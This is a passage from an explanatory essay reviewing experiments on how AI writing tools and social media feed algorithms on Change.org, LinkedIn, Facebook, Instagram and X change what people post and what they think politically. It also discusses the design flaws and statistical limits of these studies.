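Letting the model write more of the text can have a different effect. In the same researchers' trial on money and happiness, 55 people had access to a model, and the 27 who relied on it heavily wrote neutral essays nearly 70% more often than the control group. The other 28 wrote essays much like the control group's. If those essays were neutral as often as the control group's, the intention-to-treat rise across all 55 was about 34%.

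This seems to conflict with the finding by Röttger and colleagues that AI makes writers sound more extreme. The likely reason is that their models were given the writer's position and argued for it, whereas someone who asks for an essay on whether money leads to happiness may not state a position. The same model could make opinionated users sound more certain and undecided users more neutral.

### A tool released country by country

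These tests show what a model does to a text, but not how much a site's published text changes when its users are given a tool they can ignore. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Change.org, where people write petitions and collect signatures. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. After months of testing, it released the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada, about ten weeks before Australia. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and used 277,496 in the main analysis.

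Difference-in-differences combines a comparison of American petitions before and after the release with a comparison of American and Australian petitions after it. The first comparison alone wouldn't isolate the tool's effect, because petitions might have been getting longer anyway. The second alone wouldn't either, because the two countries might always have differed.

Suppose the typical petition in the three countries with the tool grew from 110 words to 170, while in Australia it grew from 110 to 115. The first change is 60 words and the second is 5. Australia's 5 words are an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, so the tool's effect is 60 − 5 = 55 words. (I.e. the change in one group minus the change in the other.) The researchers did this for many weeks at once with the equation

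Y = country + week + β × access + error

where Y is, for example, the median length of a country's petitions in one week. The country term absorbs lasting differences between countries, and the week term absorbs anything that affected all of them in the same week. Access is 1 if the country had the tool that week and 0 if it didn't, so β is the effect of having it.

This assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Nobody can observe that directly, but the trends were parallel before the release and again once Australia had the tool. A larger problem is that the main analysis has only one comparison country, Australia. If an Australian campaign had drawn an unusual number of signatures during those ten weeks, the tool would have looked harmful everywhere else. The researchers repeated the analysis with New Zealand and India as additional comparison countries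 and got similar results.

Access to the tool made the median petition about 55 words longer (interval 49 to 62), an increase of half over the previously typical 110 words. The average similarity between petitions rose by 9%. The verbs in titles shifted from words such as "stop" and "let" to words such as "implement" and "establish". These are intention-to-treat effects, and the researchers estimated that people used the tool for just over half of the petitions they wrote with access to it.

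### Why better petitions did not win more support

Raters scored the petitions written with access to the tool 0.96 standard deviations higher on writing quality and 0.86 higher on persuasiveness. Despite these large differences, the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 1.1 percentage points, a null result (interval −4.1 to 1.9). The share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 points (interval −7.7 to −1.6), which is a substantial drop because only 28% of petitions reach ten signatures.

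Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may care less about a petition they barely wrote, and so share it less. Petitions get most of their signatures through sharing on other sites, so a drop in sharing could easily outweigh better prose. If 100 people see a petition and 10% sign, it gets ten signatures. If better text raises the signing rate to 12% but only 80 people see the petition, it gets an average of 9.6. Readers may also have suspected that AI wrote the text, although the site gave no hint of this at the time, or the polished text may have lacked the local detail that makes a cause convincing. The data can't separate these explanations.

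The number of people writing petitions didn't change noticeably, which is evidence against the other explanation, that the tool attracted less committed petitioners. The researchers also looked at people who wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards. The average length of their petitions rose from 215 to 251 words, and the share that received an early comment fell from 30% to 25%. The rise in length is good evidence that the tool changed how the same people wrote. The fall in comments is weaker evidence, because people who had the tool for both petitions saw at least as large a drop between their first and second.

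The main difficulty in a trial of persuasion is that the number of signatures depends on who sees a petition as well as on what they think of it. Signatures could fall even if the petition persuaded readers more on average, or they could fall when it persuaded no one.

### Longer comments and more reactions

In a controlled experiment, researchers can control what each participant sees. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, researchers put 680 participants into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. They randomly gave each group one of four AI tools or none. People with a chat assistant wrote comments averaging 29 words, compared with 19 in the control group. All four tools led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants with the chat assistant or a tool for starting conversations rated other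 people's comments as less informative and lower in quality.

One of the tools offered three replies to any comment, which agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. People chose the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing reply 21% of the time. So a tool can offer balanced options and still produce more agreement than disagreement, although people without it may agree just as often. The experiment had 136 groups of five people, or about 27 groups per condition. People in the same conversation influence each other, so they don't count as five independent results, and the sample is effectively smaller than the number of participants.

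On LinkedIn, posts that look more AI-written get slightly more reactions. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author and found that a post scoring 0.1 higher for AI writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, received 1.5% more engagement. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of that association. Length alone accounted for 60%, and having fewer links for another 34%.

But one author's posts also differ in what they announce. Someone announcing a new job may ask a chatbot to polish the post, and get more congratulations because of the job. The detector also classed 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, so it sometimes mistakes human writing for AI. If it does so more often with polished writing, polish could raise both the detector's score and the engagement. Wu and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause.

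Before Change.org had an AI writing tool, longer and better-written petitions tended to do better. That correlation was a poor guide to the tool's effect. The tool made petitions longer and improved the writing but didn't bring in more support, and afterwards the link between quality and success weakened or even reversed. Length may have been a sign of an author's effort until the tool made long petitions easier to write.

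### Changed text and changed opinion

Ordinary tools clearly change what people publish, but this evidence doesn't establish that the tools change anyone's opinions. Neither the Change.org nor the LinkedIn study included an opinion survey, and participants in the discussion experiment weren't asked whether they had changed their minds on basic income.

A field trial would therefore have to score the posts for slant as well as survey the users. Suppose the survey finds no difference in opinion between users with and without the tool. If their posts were equally slanted, the trial didn't test persuasion, and a different tool or topic might give another result. If the posts differed in slant, the null result is evidence against persuasion.

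## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Social media researchers had to interpret similar null results from the large 2020 election experiments. Academics and Meta employees randomly varied what volunteers saw on Facebook and Instagram and surveyed them about politics. Meta, which owns both sites, paid the research costs but could not block publication.

Meta placed invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020, and nearly 200,000 people joined, as Savchuk (2023) reported in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. The surveys measured affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, and issue polarization, which is how closely people's opinions follow their party's.

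### Changing what the feed showed

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithmic feed, which ranks posts by predicted interest. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on both sites and reacted to fewer posts. They spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube.

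On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources also rose by more than two-thirds, and the share classed as uncivil fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Untrustworthy posts rose because Facebook's usual ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains. Yet there was no significant change in either kind of polarization or in political knowledge.

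This null result is harder to interpret because the chronological feed changed several things at once. Seeing more political and untrustworthy posts might make people more hostile to the other party, while seeing less incivility and spending less time on the site might make them less hostile. These effects would cancel out if they were about the same size.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds. It covered about 23,000 users over three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Without reshares, people saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also spent slightly less time on Facebook. By Iyer's figures, they spent 64% more time there than the average US monthly user, compared with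 73% more for the control group, which is a reduction of about 5%.

Polarization didn't change significantly, although the researchers had expected it to fall. People without reshares in their feeds knew less about recent news, but this may not hold for Facebook users in general.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether hearing mostly from their own side polarizes people. The researchers used Facebook's estimates of political leaning to find the friends, pages and groups that shared each participant's politics, then moved all posts from those sources down the feed. They chose the strongest demotion they could use without leaving any feeds nearly empty.

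The experiment included 23,377 Facebook users and also ran for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, a cut of about a third. On a typical day, the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the control group. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources with no clear leaning filled much of the space. People in the treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset some of the cut.

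Nyhan and colleagues chose eight attitude measures in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity, views of the candidates and beliefs about election misconduct. None changed significantly. Seven estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the eighth was 0.056 s.d.

The 0.03 s.d. figure describes only the estimates, not the largest effect the experiment could have missed. The researchers say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more, a limit four times as large and more than half the shift that slanted autocomplete produced in the 2023 laboratory study. The experiment was more sensitive for some measures. Within the sample, the smallest detectable effect on affective polarization was 0.019 s.d. But the researchers weighted their attitude estimates to represent Facebook users in general, which usually makes estimates less precise.

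### Six weeks without political ads

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before election day, they replaced all political ads in some people's feeds with non-political ones. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using data such as lists of supporters.

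The average person in the Facebook control group saw 23 political ads a week, but half saw about nine or fewer. On Instagram the average was about six. Campaigns showed most of their ads to their own supporters. Of the presidential ads that the Facebook control group saw, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% were meant to persuade, so the experiment mostly removed ads aimed at people who already supported the campaign running them.

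Removing the ads had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes, which included knowledge, polarization, turnout and votes. The confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 s.d. on either kind of polarization and 0.024 s.d. on support for Donald Trump.

These effects are small, but a campaign might pay for even smaller ones. On average, each Facebook user in the control group saw about $1.39 more presidential advertising for their own party than for the other. The researchers estimated that this gained the party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. The upper end is 0.042 votes per $1.39, or about 30 votes per $1,000. An earlier study of television ads that the researchers cite found about six. So although the experiment found no significant effect, it can't rule out that the ads were five times as cost-effective as television ads.

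### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, made the largest change by paying people to deactivate their accounts. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and offered the control group $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore had a similar experience in the first week, and the comparison covers the next five, when only one group was paid to stay away.

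During those five weeks, 15% to 20% of the deactivation group used the site on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group. Because some people kept logging in, the researchers estimated complier effects, in this case the effect of going from ordinary use to none.

The analysis included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom used the site for more than 15 minutes a day. Meta had invited 10.6 million people on Facebook, so fewer than one in 500 ended up in the analysis. The researchers weighted the results for party, race, education and account activity. But people willing to give up Facebook for $150 may differ from other users in ways that weighting can't correct.

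Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.098 s.d. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election that supported this finding. People who left Facebook before the US election may also have believed less misinformation, but that estimate was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

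Political participation fell by 0.167 s.d. in the Facebook experiment and 0.090 s.d. in the Instagram experiment, mainly because people posted about politics less and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout didn't change significantly. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 s.d., with an interval from −0.062 to just below zero, but the reduction wasn't significant after the correction either.

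Researchers scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook changed the average score by −0.026 (interval −0.046 to −0.005). Switching from Trump to Biden changes a person's score by 2, so this is equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 people switching, which could decide a close election.

The P value was 0.015, which means that if leaving Facebook had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 1.5% of the time. On its own, that would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the Facebook and Instagram experiments had 16 main outcomes between them, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The researchers had committed in advance to correcting for this with a Q value, which was 0.076, just above their threshold of 0.05.

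Two findings give some reason to take the estimate seriously. Estimates for several related outcomes, such as votes in state elections, were in the same direction, though none was significant. About 20% of the control group also reported voting differently from how they had said they would, so votes were not completely fixed. However, support for Trump fell by only 0.013 s.d. Given the usual relationship between support and votes, the researchers would have expected a fall of that size to come with a drop in the vote score of about 0.008, less than a third of their estimate.

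The advertising experiment is another reason for caution. Removing only the targeted ads appeared to raise the Trump vote score by 0.027, with an even smaller P value of 0.0069. But removing all political ads, including the targeted ones, had no significant effect, and the researchers concluded that the first result was probably due to chance. The deactivation estimate is almost the same size in the opposite direction, so it could be due to chance too. I think that estimate is a good reason to repeat the experiment but not enough to conclude that Facebook moved votes to Trump.

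### Why opinions barely moved

The surveys could detect small changes in other outcomes. Besides the drop in news knowledge, they showed that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, according to Iyer. Very insensitive surveys therefore can't fully explain the null results on attitudes. The remaining explanations have different implications for a trial of writing tools.

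Perhaps feeds don't matter much for political opinions. Nyhan and colleagues found that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, and just over half of those came from like-minded sources. At the control group's average of 267 posts a day, that is about 18 political posts, ten of them from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes three or four posts a day. Misinformation is also a tiny part of social media, and Americans rarely share it, according to the research reviewed in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*.

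A related explanation is that Facebook is only one source among many. Even people who left Facebook reported getting political information only about 4% less often, around 25 times a week instead of 26. They still heard about the election from television, friends and other websites. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, told Savchuk that people who find a feed less engaging may spend the time on cable TV or other internet forums. If this is correct, political posts could still influence people, but removing one source wouldn't reveal it.

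The experiments may also have been too short. Three months is long for an experiment, but many participants had already spent years on Facebook. Opinions could take longer to change, especially if they depend on whom people talk to and which groups they join.

The election is another possible reason. By October 2020, most Americans had heard a great deal about both candidates, and another month of posts may have added little. A smaller deactivation experiment before the 2018 midterm elections offers some support for this. It found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 s.d., while the interval in 2020 excluded effects larger than 0.04 s.d. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the presidential campaign may explain the difference, but note that the two surveys asked about different issues.

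Finally, removing something may not undo the effect it has already had. A person who became hostile to the other party after years of angry posts won't necessarily become less hostile when the posts stop. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content partly because increasing it would have raised ethical concerns, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reported that researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected that early exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect.

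Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of their intervention depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. If earlier exposure had lasting effects, newer members might have responded differently. But this is weak evidence against lasting effects, because the comparison may have included few people who had joined recently.

These explanations can be tested. If the experiments were too short, effects should grow as the months pass. If the election muted the effects, they should be larger in a quieter year or on less familiar issues. If early exposure matters most, introducing a new feature should have more effect than removing one people already use. A trial of writing tools could test this last explanation more easily than a feed experiment could, because many people have never used such a tool and researchers could randomly choose who gets it first.

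### Could small effects add up?

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, while each of the three feed experiments changed it by less than 0.03 s.d. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, made this comparison in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, which he wrote for the Integrity Institute.

Cunningham argues that the experiments were too small to show whether social media has contributed substantially to the rise. By his description, they reduced an individual's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, while that person's friends and family carried on as before. Facebook had already cut back on partisan content. After allowing for such differences, he guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure.

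If the experimental effect were the full 0.03 s.d., multiplying it by 10 or 20 would give 0.3 to 0.6 s.d., roughly a quarter to a half of the historical rise. Cunningham also says the results are consistent with social media having caused the entire rise, but that would take a multiplier of about 37, well above his own guess.

The deactivation experiment, published after the feed experiments, tests whether the feed changes were too small to reveal a large short-term effect on polarization. Suppose a 15% cut in political content reduced polarization by 0.03 s.d. If the effect were proportional, removing all political content would reduce it by 0.03 ÷ 0.15 = 0.2 s.d. But leaving Facebook reduced polarization by only about 0.03 s.d., and the upper end of the interval is 0.062. This rules out a large short-term effect, at least among people willing to leave Facebook.

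It is harder to test whether effects build up over time. If every five weeks on Facebook added another 0.031 s.d. to polarization, a year would add about 0.32 s.d. But polarization has risen by an average of only 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978, according to a study that Allcott and colleagues cite, so any effect must fade or level off.

A large lasting effect is still possible if it fades slowly. For example, years on Facebook might have made someone 0.55 s.d. more polarized, which is half of the historical rise, and 5.5% of the remaining effect might fade with every five weeks away. Their polarization would then fall by 0.055 × 0.55, or about 0.03 s.d., in the first five weeks, and by about 0.24 s.d. in a year. Another person's polarization might also fall by 0.03 s.d. in the first five weeks but then stay there, because that was all Facebook had ever added. A five-week experiment would give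 the same result for both people, but a year-long one would easily tell them apart.

The experiments also didn't settle Cunningham's point about friends and family, because they all assigned treatment to individuals. If Facebook polarizes whole communities, someone who leaves will still be surrounded by people it has influenced.

The experiments are consistent with a substantial cumulative effect, but they don't provide evidence of one. Cunningham doubts that social media explains most of the rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan talk also spreads through cable television and talk radio, and other countries with social media haven't become polarized in the same way.

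The same reasoning applies to writing tools. The earlier rough calculation for a mildly slanted tool gave an average effect of 0.005 s.d. across everyone who has it, too small for any of these experiments to have reliably detected. A null result from a trial of similar size would not rule out that such effects build up over years. But researchers shouldn't multiply a null result by 20 and treat the answer as a finding. A longer trial with repeated surveys would be much more informative.

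### The comparison feed changed during the study

The control group in the chronological feed experiment had Facebook's algorithmic feed, but Meta changed the usual algorithm during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news around the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

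Using a separate Meta dataset on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until early March 2021. The experiment ran until 23 December, so a little over half of it took place during this period.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (The rise of more than two-thirds described earlier is the same difference, measured relative to the algorithmic feed.) Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this gap, which readers could easily have taken as evidence that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

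For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equal amount of algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. If the cut applied only after the election, the figure would have been about 68. By this rough estimate, the algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content in either case, but the gap would have been 22 or 32 posts instead of 41.

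This calculation assumes that the measures didn't affect the chronological feed, and it combines two definitions of "untrustworthy". Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated news sites. The true effect could be larger than 24%, because false claims about the election may have been spreading unusually fast at the time. The public doesn't know when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

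Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had compared the existing algorithm with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues respond that this caveat doesn't cover a control condition that changed during the experiment. I think they're right, because a reader would take "the existing algorithm" to mean the one Facebook normally used.

The random assignment is still valid and the differences between the groups are real, because both groups lived through the same weeks. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily altered, so its results may not apply to the algorithm people used before or after that period.

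The implications for the null results on attitudes, which Bagchi and colleagues did not reanalyse, are less clear. The emergency measures made the two feeds differ more in misinformation, which should have made any effect of misinformation on opinions easier to detect. But they may also have removed some of the content through which the usual algorithm polarizes people. In that case, the normal algorithm could be more polarizing than the one in the experiment, but we can't tell from the published averages.

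The measures also matter for the other experiments. Later research from the same collaboration, summarized by Iyer, found that views of widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. The deactivation experiment included those two weeks, so its control group was using Facebook when it had unusually little of this misinformation. Deactivating Facebook under ordinary conditions might have had a different effect. Facebook's feed also kept changing after the study, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a later drop in how much news it showed.

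The researchers did keep detailed records of what participants saw. On 2 and 3 November, a technical fault gave the treatment group in the like-minded experiment more posts from their own side. Nyhan and colleagues could see and report the fault because they had daily exposure figures. A similar record of changes to the ranking system would have let readers compare the results before and after the emergency measures.

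Researchers testing a writing tool would need to keep such a record for the control group as well. Suppose the control group has a company's ordinary "Improve my post" button and the treatment group has a version adjusted to be less slanted. If the company updates the ordinary button's model halfway through the experiment, the difference between the two versions could shrink or disappear even though the treatment version hasn't changed. The researchers should record the model and instructions behind each version and the date of every change. They could also run the same test drafts through both versions every week to catch changes the company forgot to mention.

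## Experiments on X run without the company

Most of the Meta experiments took away something people had used for years, so they couldn't show what happens when people first get it. On X, researchers could test both taking a feature away and introducing it. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, under the "For you" tab, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, under "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one tab or the other.

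### Two experiments in one

In July 2023, the polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel for the study. It screened out 3,434 people who used X less than several times a month. Of the rest, 8,363 agreed to take part and 6,043 completed the first survey, which asked which feed they were using. About 76% had the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had the chronological one.

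The survey software then assigned each person to one of the two feeds at random, regardless of which one they already had. The researchers offered $2.50 to people who kept to the assigned feed and came back for a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 people completed both surveys.

This gave the researchers two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, about half had to switch to the algorithmic feed and the others stayed on the chronological one. Comparing these two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of switching it off.

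Without access to X's records, the researchers couldn't see which tab most people were using. They offered participants extra money to run a browser extension at the end of each survey, and 599 people did so in the second survey. The extension showed that about 89% of the people who ran it were on their assigned feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Both figures are imperfect, because the extension checked people only at moments they knew about and the self-reported figure depends on their honesty.

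If the remaining 15% in each group used the other feed, the share using a given feed differed between the groups by 85 − 15 = 70 percentage points. The complier effect would be the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.7, or about 40% larger. Gauthier and colleagues describe their estimates of the two effects as very similar.

The dropout rate was 1.8 percentage points higher among people who had to change feeds than among people who could keep theirs. The researchers recalculated under pessimistic assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts didn't explain the results.

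### Opinions moved in one direction only

Switching the algorithm on made people's answers more conservative, by 0.12 s.d. (interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. People who switched it on gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and more favourable to the Kremlin's position on the war in Ukraine.

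Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. The same index shifted by an estimated 0.017 s.d. in the conservative direction. The P value of 0.453 implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a liberal shift even a third as large as the conservative shift from switching the algorithm on is unlikely.

A significant result in one group and a null result in another don't prove that the effects differ, because the null estimate may be imprecise. Here, though, the null estimate is the more precise of the two. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate for switching off would have been about −0.12 instead of 0.017. That gap of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

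The averages for individual questions show the same pattern.

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

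The people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. We'd expect this if using the algorithm changes opinions and the change lasts. But people who started on different feeds also differ in other ways, so the similar percentages could partly be a coincidence.

Neither switch changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. Both estimates were within 0.005 s.d. of zero, and their P values imply that effects larger than about 0.04 s.d. are unlikely. People didn't become more likely to call themselves Republicans, even as they moved towards Republican positions on the news. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. If they had measured only polarization, as a study of social media easily might, they would have reported null results for both switches.

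The 0.12 s.d. shift is less certain than the contrast with switching off might suggest. It comes from only a quarter of the sample, and the true effect could be a third of the estimate. Only the second survey included the questions about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities, so each person's answers couldn't be compared with earlier ones. The comparison instead relies on the lottery to make the groups similar, and adjusting for party and other characteristics made little difference. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely moving, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

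### The accounts people kept

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they hadn't expected the effect to go only one way. Their explanation is that the algorithm introduces people to new accounts and they follow some of them. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

The first step was to find out what the algorithm shows. The extension saved the first 100 posts under both tabs, and a language model labelled them. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of posts from political activists was also higher in the algorithmic feed (27.3%, compared with 21.5%), while the share from news organizations was lower (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

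The drop in news was much larger than the rise in conservative posts, so people may have changed their views because they saw less reporting rather than because activists persuaded them. The group that switched the algorithm off saw considerably more news afterwards, from both liberal and conservative outlets, yet their opinions stayed the same. This is some evidence against this explanation, though seven weeks of extra news may not undo the effect of years of seeing less.

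The researchers also looked at whom people followed, using the public account lists of 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who were switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. In the group that was switched, the share of conservative activists among followed accounts also rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom people followed.

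These differences are statistically significant but based on small numbers of people. Only 556 of the people who shared their usernames had started on the chronological feed. In a group of about 280, a difference of 3.7 percentage points is roughly ten people.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from the "Following" tab of people who had just spent seven weeks on "For you". The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could see what that tab would have shown them. The algorithm doesn't choose the posts in the "Following" tab, so a difference there should reflect the accounts people follow. For these people, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the tab was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed (interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. The sample is again small. If a quarter of the 599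 people who ran the extension had started on the chronological feed, this comparison involves about 150 people.

So there is reasonable evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed, and that this changed what their chronological feeds contained. The researchers didn't test whether the new accounts kept people's opinions from moving back. That would have required randomly assigning people to keep or unfollow those accounts.

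They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. The people whose opinions shifted were still using it when they took the second survey. The people who switched it off were habitual users, and nobody had recorded their opinions before they first used it. Costa writes in *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from Bocconi University, that "the influence persisted even when the algorithm was switched off". That may well be true, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, by comparing different people.

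### People who had chosen the chronological feed

The comparison could mislead if the two kinds of user respond differently to the same change. X gives everyone the algorithmic feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older than the others, used X more often, and were more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news. Perhaps the algorithm affects people like them but has little effect on others. Switching it off would then not change the opinions of people used to the algorithmic feed, because it had never changed them.

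Gauthier and colleagues checked in two ways whether the kind of person mattered more than the feed they had been using. They gave more weight to chronological users who resembled the algorithmic users, and vice versa, and the results held. They also used each person's characteristics to predict which feed they started on. If the kind of person mattered more, people who looked like typical chronological users should have responded more strongly, whichever feed they had actually started on, but they didn't.

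These checks cover only what the survey asked about. It didn't measure traits such as wanting control over what one reads, which might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to losing it. The researchers acknowledge that such differences may contribute to the asymmetry.

Most of the chronological users were also probably not new to algorithmic feeds. Twitter introduced one in 2016, and many of them had presumably used it before turning it off. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), pointed out that the study doesn't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform. The effect on a newcomer could be larger if these users had already followed some of the accounts the algorithm recommends.

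A better test would start with people who had never chosen either feed, such as new users. Researchers could randomly assign half of them to the algorithmic feed, then turn the algorithm off for some of that half after a few months. Everyone would come from the same population, so any difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off couldn't be due to an earlier choice of feed.

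### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Another experiment on X shows that experiments on habitual users can find effects even if people's opinions don't move back when the algorithm is switched off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left people on the algorithmic feed and changed the order of its posts. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

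Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared. The researchers' server picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Any post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The server then sent back the reordered feed, adding about three seconds the first time someone opened X. The control group had the same delay, so slow loading couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

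The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of changed feeds. It included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, divided between two experiments that each had a control group. The first, with 727 participants, tested moving hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. The second, with 529, tested adding hostile posts from the feeds of people on the same political side, which raised the number by 23%.

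The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because if the posts had no effect, the probability of results at least this large in both predicted directions would be about 0.0175 × 0.018, or 3 in 10,000.

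The researchers compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, used the same comparison to argue that two degrees is meaningful. The comparison conveys only the size of the shifts, because the long-term rise is a lasting change across the population, and Piccardi and colleagues didn't test whether their effect lasted beyond the next day. They also found that hostile posts made people report more anger and sadness when answering questions in the feed, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the final survey.

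Adding a hostile post may have had more effect than removing one. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The cut removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day and the increase added about four, yet the two changed people's feelings by similar amounts. However, the researchers drew the added posts from the most hostile available, and the intervals are so wide that the two effects could easily differ in size.

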